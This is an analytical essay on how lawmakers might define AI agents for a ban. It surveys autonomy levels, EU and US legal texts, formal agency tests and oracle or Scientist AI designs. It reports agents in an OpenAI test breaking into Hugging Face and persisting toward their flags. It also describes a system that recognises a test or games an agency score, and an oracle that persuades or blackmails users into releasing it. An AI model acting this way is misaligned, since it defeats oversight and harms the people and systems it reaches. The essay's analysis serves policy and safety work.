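Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that the benefits of full autonomy, the highest level, do not justify its risks. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues do not object to the lower levels, where a person or a programmer still sets the limits.

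The base model, the chat assistant, the reasoning model and the oracle all belong at the lowest level if the software only displays what they write. A recommender belongs near the bottom, however many people it influences, because it chooses among items the platform already holds. The coding agent belongs at the top, and it is also an ordinary commercial product. About three-quarters of the systems in the first AI Agent Index specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. A ban that sounds narrow would therefore, if read strictly, remove some of the most popular agents on sale.

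Mitchell and colleagues soften this by objecting to code that goes beyond predefined constraints. A sandbox is a predefined constraint, so a developer could say that a sandboxed coding agent is not fully autonomous, as OpenAI could have done at the start of the July test.

The ranking also doesn't depend on ability. A weak model that writes and runs faulty scripts ranks at the top level, above a much stronger model with a fixed list of tools, even if those tools can transfer money.

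Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, includes ability in his definition. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would stop developers from building such systems at or above human level but allow powerful AI that lacks at least one of the three properties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly divides agency into intelligence, goals and means of acting, but Aguirre treats generality as a separate property.

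Requiring autonomy, generality and intelligence together exempts both of the systems that tied in the table. The recommender is autonomous but does only one thing, and the reasoning model without tools is general and intelligent but has little autonomy. A coding agent built on the same model might have all three, depending on how much generality and intelligence is too much, but requiring all three properties does not set those thresholds. Aguirre relies partly on limits on computing power to make the boundary enforceable.

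If a rule applies only to systems that combine several properties, a developer can avoid it by selling the components separately. A company could legally offer the reasoning model and leave customers to add the autonomy.

### What the European definitions cover

European law does not define agents, so it has no cut-off for agency. The European Commission sees broad agreement that an AI agent must be able to take in information from its environment and act on it in ways that may affect that environment. For example, an agent might issue function calls, which are structured requests to other software. Still, the Commission thinks two existing definitions in the AI Act are enough to cover agents.

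Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. It must also infer from its inputs how to produce results that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The Act's examples of such results are predictions, recommendations, decisions and content. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems.

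These definitions mention autonomy and generality but do not use them to define an agent. An AI system may have almost any level of autonomy and need not adapt, and the definitions do not mention planning. The forecasting oracle is an AI system because it produces predictions, and the recommender is one because it produces recommendations. The chat assistant, the reasoning model and the coding agent are also AI systems, and each contains a general-purpose model. The base model is a general-purpose model, but it becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds components such as an interface. The scaffold alone is neither an AI system nor a general-purpose model, because it does not infer anything.

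Article 3(1) would be far too broad as the boundary of a ban, since it covers spam filters. It works in the AI Act because most of the Act's duties also depend on what the system is for. The definition of a general-purpose model would be too narrow, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's prototype research model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, although GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the July test, would not.

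Degrees of agency matter later in the Act. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings additional duties, and it says the model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. (The Act also presumes such risk above a certain amount of training computation.) Officials can therefore weigh a list of features case by case, without a fixed cut-off. That is workable when the result is a duty to assess and manage risks, but a developer facing a prohibition would need to know which systems were banned before starting work.

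### Agents built from a single model

Official descriptions that single out agents can be too narrow. In the preprint *Mind the Gap*, postgraduate researchers Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with technical documentation from six AI developers. They warn that defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems creates a safe harbour for Level 3. By their definition, a Level 3 agent uses one model to plan and carry out several steps, with tools, but does not persist afterwards.

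Their clearest example is guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. It distinguishes simple "AI agents" from "agentic AI", a term it reserves for systems that coordinate several communicating sub-agents. It also mentions persistent memory. The coding agent is one model in one scaffold, so it would not be agentic AI under this definition, even though it scores highest of the seven test systems on Chan's list.

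OpenAI never meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work together, so a rule limited to systems that a developer designed to coordinate sub-agents would not have covered them when the test began.

Osmond and Jego object to the idea that autonomy is a matter of degree. They attribute it to a structural change, from having a model produce one output to running it in a scaffold's loop. They argue that an advanced LLM used only to generate text has no agency, while an older, smaller one that runs in such a loop and has permission to change a database is highly agentic. An inspector can check for a loop and for permissions by reading the scaffold's code, which is much easier than grading goal complexity.

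But a loop is not enough to identify an agent, because a thermostat also acts, measures the result and acts again. Osmond and Jego themselves rely on levels when they criticize the safe harbour. Some Level 3 systems deserve more concern than others, and a yes-or-no question about architecture cannot distinguish a homework helper that runs arithmetic from an agent with a company's passwords.

Their own proposed definition has a different problem. Among other features, it requires an agentic system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". That may describe what developers promise in their documentation, but in a prohibition it would have the perverse effect of exempting an agent that broke out of its guardrails.

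### Agents in three American bills

The same difficulty appears in Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which began as a discussion draft. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The draft text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large online platform on that user's behalf. The agent must do so "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The draft does not define the word "agent". Its definition depends on the relationship between the software and the user, so a simple script that reorders printer ink might qualify if it met the other conditions.

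This makes sense in a law that gives agents access to platforms. Providers will want their products to meet the definition, so Warner can use it to demand good conduct from them. Under a ban, developers will want to fall outside the definition. If a ban borrowed Warner's wording, a developer could escape it by keeping no documentation or by making the user's permission impossible to revoke.

A two-page summary from the same office, *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), describes agents in general as systems that perceive their surroundings and decide what to do, with little human supervision, "in service of a defined goal". They may act autonomously or follow rules or objectives that somebody set in advance. The list doesn't specify how much of each feature a system must have, and like the broadest definition of an agent, it includes a thermostat. This is harmless in a short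 summary, but it shows how much a feature list depends on an unstated sense of how much perceiving and deciding is enough.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, also responds to the July break-in. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they were introducing it on 3 September, but their announcement gives 9 September. The bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents.

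The bill would not ban building agents. Lawler rejected that approach, saying "A pause is not a safeguard", as IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported. The announcement, Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), does not define an agent. But it promises guidance on keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, which requires deciding what counts as an agent. NIST's existing definition of an AI system, which Osmond and Jego quote, is too broad to help much. It covers any machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions or recommendations for a given set of objectives, so an inventory based on it would include the forecasting oracle and every spam filter.

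A loose definition does less harm in an inventory than in a ban. It makes the inventory longer, so a hospital would spend some staff time recording a few harmless programs as agents. Under a ban, a developer would lose any harmless program that fit the definition.

A third bill focuses on harm, which makes the definition of an agent less important. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act after a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply federal computer-crime law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A court would still have to decide whether the software was an agent,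 but usually after a break-in, when it would have a record of what the software had done.

### Two small bans already in force

A few organisations have banned agents internally. In 2025 the European Commission began opening online meetings with an etiquette slide that included the line "No AI Agents are allowed". It later confirmed that the ban was formal, but gave no reason. The rule concerned meeting assistants, which join a video call to record, transcribe and summarise it.

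Such an assistant is barely an agent by most research lists, because it has one narrow task, doesn't need to plan, and affects the world only by producing a file of notes. It would probably fail the AI Agent Index's requirements for goal complexity and generality. By those lists, "agent" was the wrong word for what the ban targeted. Read literally, the ban also covered things that nobody seems to have had in mind, such as a coding agent working on a participant's laptop during the call. It also left some people unsure about ordinary recording. The head of one software company asked whether a video recorder without AI was still allowed.

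The vague wording probably did little harm. Everyone in the meeting could see who was participating, and an official could remove an unwanted participant and explain the rule immediately.

The online marketplace eBay drafted its rule more carefully. Its user agreement had long restricted robots and scrapers, and a version that took effect in February 2026 added "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" and any end-to-end process that tries to place orders without human review. Users need eBay's permission to use any of these. The agreement doesn't define "buy-for-me agents", which is a product label, or "LLM-driven bots", which names a technology. The last phrase describes conduct, so it applies whether or not the software plans, learns or contains a language model.

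eBay's terms prohibit using the coding agent to shop on the site, but not to fix bugs elsewhere. They also prohibit a crude script that buys anything under ten dollars, although it would score close to zero for planning. A user who approves each purchase has supplied human review, but the general restriction on automated access might still apply to the bot. If Warner's bill became law, a platform with more than 50 million American customers could no longer exclude registered agents in this way.

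Each rule regulates what software does in one place, and the organisation that wrote the rule controls access there. The European Commission can remove a bot from a call, and eBay can close an account. A ban on building agents would apply before the software had joined a meeting or bought anything, so an inspector could judge the system only by its features.

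## Formal tests of agency

With a feature list, someone still has to decide how much autonomy or planning is enough. A mathematical definition might remove the need for that judgment, because two inspectors who ran the same calculation would get the same answer. Researchers have proposed tests based on how a system responds to experiments, how well a goal predicts its behaviour, and what happens inside its neural network. Only the last kind came with a proposal for legal limits, but a legislature could adopt any of the tests.

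### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to be profitable, and it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

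Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. Going right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have found the cheese just as often before the change, but it would carry on turning right.

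Further experiments can identify the goal. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of many such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent behaves optimally in every situation. Under weaker assumptions, it still finds an agent's decisions but may also report some where there are none.

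### The thermostat, the base model and their makers

A thermostat on its own is not an agent under this test, because it does not adapt. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold. But engineers who knew about the alteration would have designed a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, in RL, they generally do not count a trained policy that no longer learns as an agent, but they do count the policy together with its training process.

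By the same reasoning, a base model fails the test on its own but passes in one respect when considered together with its training process. It fails on its own because its weights no longer change after training, so it assigns the same probabilities to the next token after a given passage whatever anyone does with its text. The combined system passes in one respect because training would have produced different weights if the training software had scored predictions differently. But training would not have responded to a change in how text affects readers, because people had already written the documents and the model's predictions could not alter them. The combined system is therefore an agent with the goal of accurate prediction, not goals in the outside world.

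A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. A coding agent that gets an error message can try another command, and a chat assistant can change its advice when a user explains that circumstances have changed. Kenton and colleagues observe that humans can easily be told about such changes in ordinary language, and so can LLMs. There is therefore a good case that the coding agent passes the test even without considering its training. It is less clear that the base model passes, since it may follow an error message with a new command only because a human writer would have done so.

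*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the causal definition into a scale. To have agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. This excludes the thermostat, which does only the first. An LLM rates modestly because, although it adapts to its context, it represents outcomes only as correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car rates higher on outcomes because it models what steering and braking will do. A legislature would again have to choose a cut-off, and any cut-off that included LLMs would apparently include self-driving cars too.

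### Where the system begins and ends

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether any system has agency depends on arbitrary choices by the observer, including where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In court, each side would choose the boundary that suited its case, so a developer would draw it around the finished weights and a prosecutor would include the training run.

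If a statute included the whole creation process, all seven test systems would pass. Even the bare scaffold would pass, because its programmers would have written it differently if its commands had different effects, and a can opener would pass for the same reason. If the statute excluded the creation process, it would miss a trained policy that had learned one fixed routine for breaking into servers. A legislature could compromise by counting automated training but not human design. The statute would then exclude an ordinary thermostat and cover RL policies, but it would also cover a harmless heating controller trained with RL.

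To apply the causal test to a recommender, an inspector might need to know how its model of the user was built, as well as examine the finished product. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that this model predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If the developer built it from records of past users, a change in how people respond to videos would change the predicted clicks, and with them the recommender's choices. By the causal test, the recommender would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Another method of building the user model could avoid this, but the original diagram of the system looks the same in both cases.

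Running the experiment on a real platform would mean changing how its users respond to what they see. A simulation is more practical, but it brings back the problem that a capable system might recognise the test and choose not to adapt.

The result also depends on which variables the inspector measures. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a variable can change which others count as decisions or goals, and that a coarser description may affect whether the algorithm finds an agent. In one of their examples, the algorithm treats a human and a robot with the same goal as a single agent. That would be awkward in a law about AI assistants, because the test might be unable to separate an assistant from its user if their goals match exactly.

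Passing the causal test is weak evidence that a system is dangerous, since even the mouse passes. A ban based on the test would still need a separate threshold for capability, as the proposal to ban long-term planning agents does.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no test. It uses another of Dennett's ideas, that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

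The observer cannot simply assume perfect pursuit of the goal, because clumsy agents have goals too. For each level of success that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible in every other way. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) MEG uses whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does:

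MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

The utility function *U* represents the goal by giving each outcome a value. The system's actual policy is π, and π′ ranges over the observer's candidate policies. The decision *D* has n_D options, and E_π is the average over what the system does. The logarithms are natural.

With two options, the calculation is short. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right:

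- If it always goes towards the cheese, the observer can predict every move with certainty, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The difference is ln 2, so the mouse scores about 0.69.
- If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best candidate policy does too. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, so the mouse scores about 0.19.
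- If it moves at random, assuming a goal adds nothing, and it scores 0.

The score falls quickly as mistakes increase. A mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five scores little more than a quarter of the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores the maximum, 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the system's results are to be accidental, whether good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues mention that changing the sign would make such scores negative.

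MEG is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect. It therefore distinguishes the reasoning model without tools from the coding agent, even though they have the same weights, whereas the definition of a long-term planning agent treats the two alike. If the goal is deleting files on a server, the reasoning model scores zero unless somebody acts on its answers, while the coding agent may score well above zero.

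### Using the score in a law

The maximum MEG score grows with the number of decisions. For example, a thermostat might decide once a minute whether the heating should be on. If there is only one right choice each time and the thermostat always makes it, it would score 1,440 × ln 2, or about 998, over a day for the goal of keeping the room at the set temperature. A system that makes a single choice between launching a cyberattack and doing nothing cannot score more than ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing by the number of decisions would not help much, because the thermostat would still get 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal, and the thermostat provides plenty of evidence that it pursues a harmless one.

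The score also depends on how hard the task is, so a developer that wanted a low score could ask for an easy test. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the walker towards it. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 16.8 when the goal was three squares, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of goal-directed behaviour. With four squares, the score rose slightly, to 18.9.

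A developer could also add just enough random behaviour to pass an inspection and remove it afterwards. In another experiment in the same world, a policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20.

A regulator must also know which goal to look for. MacDermott and colleagues offer a version for unknown goals, in which an algorithm searches through many possible utility functions and reports the highest score it finds. If a neural network represents the possible goals, the search may miss the highest-scoring one, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. A regulator enforcing a cap could use a high score to show that a system was over the limit, but a system with a low score might be over it too.

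Allowing every possible goal creates the opposite problem. Any system that behaves without randomness can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. To test the chat assistant or the forecasting oracle, a regulator would have to choose an effect of the text to measure, such as whether readers buy a product or change their vote.

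Records of past behaviour are not enough either, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment. To calculate the score after the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators would have needed a working copy of the test network and of whatever the agents could reach from it, as well as the agents' transcripts.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. One difficulty is deciding how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. An inspector could have measured OpenAI's agents against the goal of retrieving flags, satisfying the scorer or learning how the scorer worked, and each goal would probably have given a different result.

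Agents that respond to each other create another difficulty. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse may be making a similar judgment about it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that accounting for this mutual influence makes the calculation intractable. Their example has two mice, whereas about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during OpenAI's test.

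A law can tolerate some arbitrariness in its tests. Regulators measure a car's fuel consumption on a standard driving cycle that nobody follows exactly, and they could likewise specify a standard environment and a list of goals for AI systems. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings. But an AI system's score in the standard environment may not carry over to others, whereas a car that does well on the test cycle will do at least roughly as well on a similar road. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different parts of the environment.

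One theorem might help a legislature that wanted to ban long-term planners. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. An inspector could therefore find evidence of a goal that lies years away without waiting years. But a system that cares only about tomorrow can score just as high, so a short test could not distinguish a long-term planner from a myopic system that the ban would permit.

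### Reading agency from a model's activations

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, the 2025 paper that proposes a legal maximum for agency, looks inside the model instead. Its authors, Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want to measure agency separately from intelligence. They divide it into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and habits of decision across tasks.
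- Independent operation is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions without checking with a person.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail.

As an LLM processes a passage, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read some property from them. Chen and colleagues (2024) had used probes to find a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and had let users adjust those estimates from a dashboard. Boddy and Joseph propose similar "agency sliders". They would train probes for each dimension on scenarios with several steps, and then change the activations while the model runs:

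h ← h + αv.

In this formula, *h* is the activations at some layer of the network, *v* is the direction that corresponds to, for example, more persistence, and α sets how far *h* is moved in that direction. Software would adjust α until a second probe, with a scale from −1 to 1, gave the reading the operator had chosen.

Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and prohibit the development or deployment of systems above a maximum level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. Boddy and Joseph argue that internal readings are harder to fake than outputs, which a deceptive agent might choose strategically. If they are right, these readings would help regulators assess systems that behave well only because they recognise a test.

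Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say their approach still needs empirical validation. The closest later work appears to be *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which recovered a rough map and some planned moves from the activations of an LLM navigating a grid. It did not test the three dimensions or the sliders. No one has shown that an LLM has a direction for persistence that means the same thing when the model is fixing a bug as when it is negotiating a contract.

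One reason for doubt, from Rajcic and Søgaard, is that different networks may pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against agency sliders, because the networks were tiny and the classifiers used weights, not activations. But it suggests that a regulator should not expect a probe made for one model to work on another.

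A regulator would need details of the scaffold as well as the model's activations, obtained either directly or from a willing developer. A scaffold can require a person's approval before every command, which limits independent operation without changing the model, so a probe of the model would not detect this limit. Neither a scaffold by itself nor an ordinary thermostat has activations to read, so at least the simplest harmless devices would not be covered.

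The readings would vary with the environment too, since activations depend on the text the model is processing. Boddy and Joseph plan to calibrate the sliders on a standard set of tasks, with one unit of push equal to one standard deviation in the probe's readings. They expect this to give the settings a stable meaning across models. But if one model's persistence varies widely and another's hardly at all, a push of one standard deviation could correspond to quite different behaviour in each. A legal ceiling would need to refer to something outside the model, such as how many failed attempts it makes before it stops and asks for help.

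Even an accurate measurement would be an imperfect guide to danger. Goal persistence fits the July break-in, since agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to get their flags, and less persistent agents might have given up. But a weak model that endlessly retries a crossword clue is also persistent. Because Boddy and Joseph separate agency from intelligence, that model could exceed a limit on agency that a far more capable but less persistent model would meet. They also recommend high persistence, for reliability, in agents that run critical infrastructure, along with low rigidity and little independence. Rigidity could also be a safeguard if an agent's fixed preference were to ask permission.

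A ceiling on these readings would also be easy to evade. The slider changes a model's activations while the model runs but doesn't change its weights, so whoever runs the model can turn the slider back up. If the weights are public, anyone could run the model without the slider. A ban on developing high-agency models would therefore have to use readings taken with the slider off.

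## Oracles, tools and predictors

A legislature could describe a kind of powerful AI that developers may still build, instead of defining agents. Society would lose much less from a ban if such systems existed and could do most of the useful work. Researchers have proposed several candidates, called oracles, tools and predictors. They disagree about what makes a system safe, so a program that meets one definition may not meet another.

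### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition limits how the system interacts with its users but does not specify how it works internally. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat the oracle as an agent that maximises reward and would escape if it could. Such an oracle is a boxed agent, much like BoMAI, so a ban on agents that exempted all oracles would exempt some agents.

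Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a different distinction, between tools and agents, in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. In his account, both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent carries out A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide.

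Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the following month that a driver can judge a route easily, but a plan to cure a disease might have far too many consequences for anyone to read through. A person who approves a plan without understanding it provides little protection. To summarise those consequences well, the tool would have to know which ones people care about, and giving it that knowledge is much of what makes a safe agent hard to build.

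Karnofsky's tool would also fit the definition of a long-term planning agent in the *Science* proposal if its plans reached far enough ahead. It ranks plans by how well they serve a goal, and the definition has no exception for planners that leave the last step to a person. The proposed ban could therefore prohibit a sufficiently capable tool, even though Karnofsky offered tools as an alternative to agents.

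In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four types of system. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues broad, long-range aims without waiting for commands. A tool is software that does not pursue goals. Bostrom doubted that very capable software would remain a tool. A program that solves problems by powerful search may find a solution nobody intended, and the search may come to include plans, such as a plan to obtain more computing power.

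### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a capable system that is not an agent is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI must have three properties to pose the danger of losing control:

- intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge;
- goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others;
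- affordances, the means to act on the world.

Removing any one of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goal-directedness and limits the affordances. Bengio and his co-authors restrict two properties rather than one because agency comes in degrees and a safety measure can fail.

Their standard for goal-directedness is strict. Suppose a developer trains a program to sort X-rays into healthy and diseased, and rewards it only for assigning high probability to the correct label. By their standard the program has no goal, but it would have a preference if the developer counted one kind of mistake twice as heavily as the other. A hospital might want that preference to avoid missing tumours, and a law based on this standard would have to exempt such harmless cases.

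Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. Given a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, the inference machine estimates the probability of *Y* given *X*. For example, *X* might describe a patient and a treatment, and *Y* might be the statement that the patient will recover within a month. For a given set of data and starting assumptions there is one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have. The exception is a question with contradictory premises. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*, and if *X* is impossible this is zero divided by zero. Any answer would then fit, so a guardrail should reject the question. The system also keeps no memory between questions, because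 an agent needs a lasting record of its goal.

Training on ordinary text could reintroduce goals, since people write to persuade, sell and deceive. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, is developing. It converts each claim in the training data into a statement about who made it. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain author wrote this on a certain date, and the system estimates the shape of the Earth separately. If pranksters filled the internet with such claims, the system would learn more about the pranksters without having to accept that the Earth is flat.

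The other main safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that training does not depend on what happens after people use the system's answers. The developer trains on a fixed set of data and must not reward an answer because it led to a good result. This excludes the usual forms of RL.

The 2026 version also has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of argument, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral. The estimator can reject a misleading argument from the generator, just as a mathematician can check a proof from someone she distrusts.

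If the system has to act, ordinary code supplies the agency. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and another layer of software checks the estimates against safety limits before allowing the installation. The whole system acts on the world in pursuit of a goal, and only the predictor is supposed to be free of goals. A law that exempted Scientist AI would therefore have to specify whether the exemption covered only the predictor or also the software around it.

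LawZero was still developing Scientist AI in March 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states what converting the training data must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. Scientist AI is therefore evidence that a highly capable non-agentic system may be possible, but it is not yet an example of one.

### Answers that affect the world

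One objection is that answering a question is itself an action. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst-case assumption that at least one answer an oracle could give would lead its users to release it, for example by persuading or blackmailing them. If escape brings the highest reward, an intelligent oracle will give that answer.

Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting the effects of an answer differs from choosing an answer because of its effects. A bathroom scale may cause its owner to skip lunch, but it doesn't display a number for that purpose. A good predictor will model how its forecasts influence people, as it models other facts about the world. It becomes an agent only if something in its training favoured forecasts that bring about particular results.

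Whether the reply holds depends on the details of training, and an objective that sounds harmless can undermine it. An AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions would have a reason to make the world more predictable. Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* warns that a powerful system with different values from ours is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". In an extreme case, such a system might fill the universe with tiny agents that ask it easy questions.

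Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider limiting the oracle's output. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that people have judged to be safe, perhaps only "yes" and "no". This protects users even from an oracle that is trying to escape, but it is hard to extend to longer answers. Suppose the longest message known to be safe is 5 bits, which allows 32 answers. An operator who needs 10 bits might get the first half from one oracle and the second from another. The halves can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and nobody has checked that all the combinations are safe.

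A forecasting oracle that returns a whole-number percentage has only 101 possible answers, so a single answer can do little to persuade anyone. If a customer asks it a thousand questions, it could have far more influence, but only if it could coordinate its answers. That is one reason for Scientist AI to treat each question separately.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor without any wish to influence people still has a problem when its forecast changes the outcome. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle said nothing. Investors and customers read the forecast, so if the oracle predicts a profit of *o*, the actual profit is

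0.7 × 6 + 0.6*o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*.

A forecast of 6 is wrong because it leads to a profit of 7.8. A correct forecast must satisfy *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 10.5. If the oracle forecasts 10.5, the company earns that amount only because the oracle predicted it.

Only one forecast makes itself true here, but in other cases several do. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a founder asks an oracle for the probability that her startup will succeed, and her investors will see the answer. If the oracle says 0.1, they lose interest and the probability really is 0.1. If it says 0.9, they invest and the probability really is 0.9. An answer of 0.8 also makes itself true, though only precariously. All three forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. Whatever does determine it also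 determines the startup's likely outcome, so a system that had learned to prefer one kind of outcome could act on that preference without ever making a false prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. At all other times the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

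R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation. The negative squared error, −(F − *o*)², is such a score. The oracle can earn reward only when no one reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when the software hid its forecasts, but not when people could read them. For the company in the example, the network would learn to predict a profit of 6, which is correct if the forecast stays hidden, but the company would earn 7.8 if the forecast were published.

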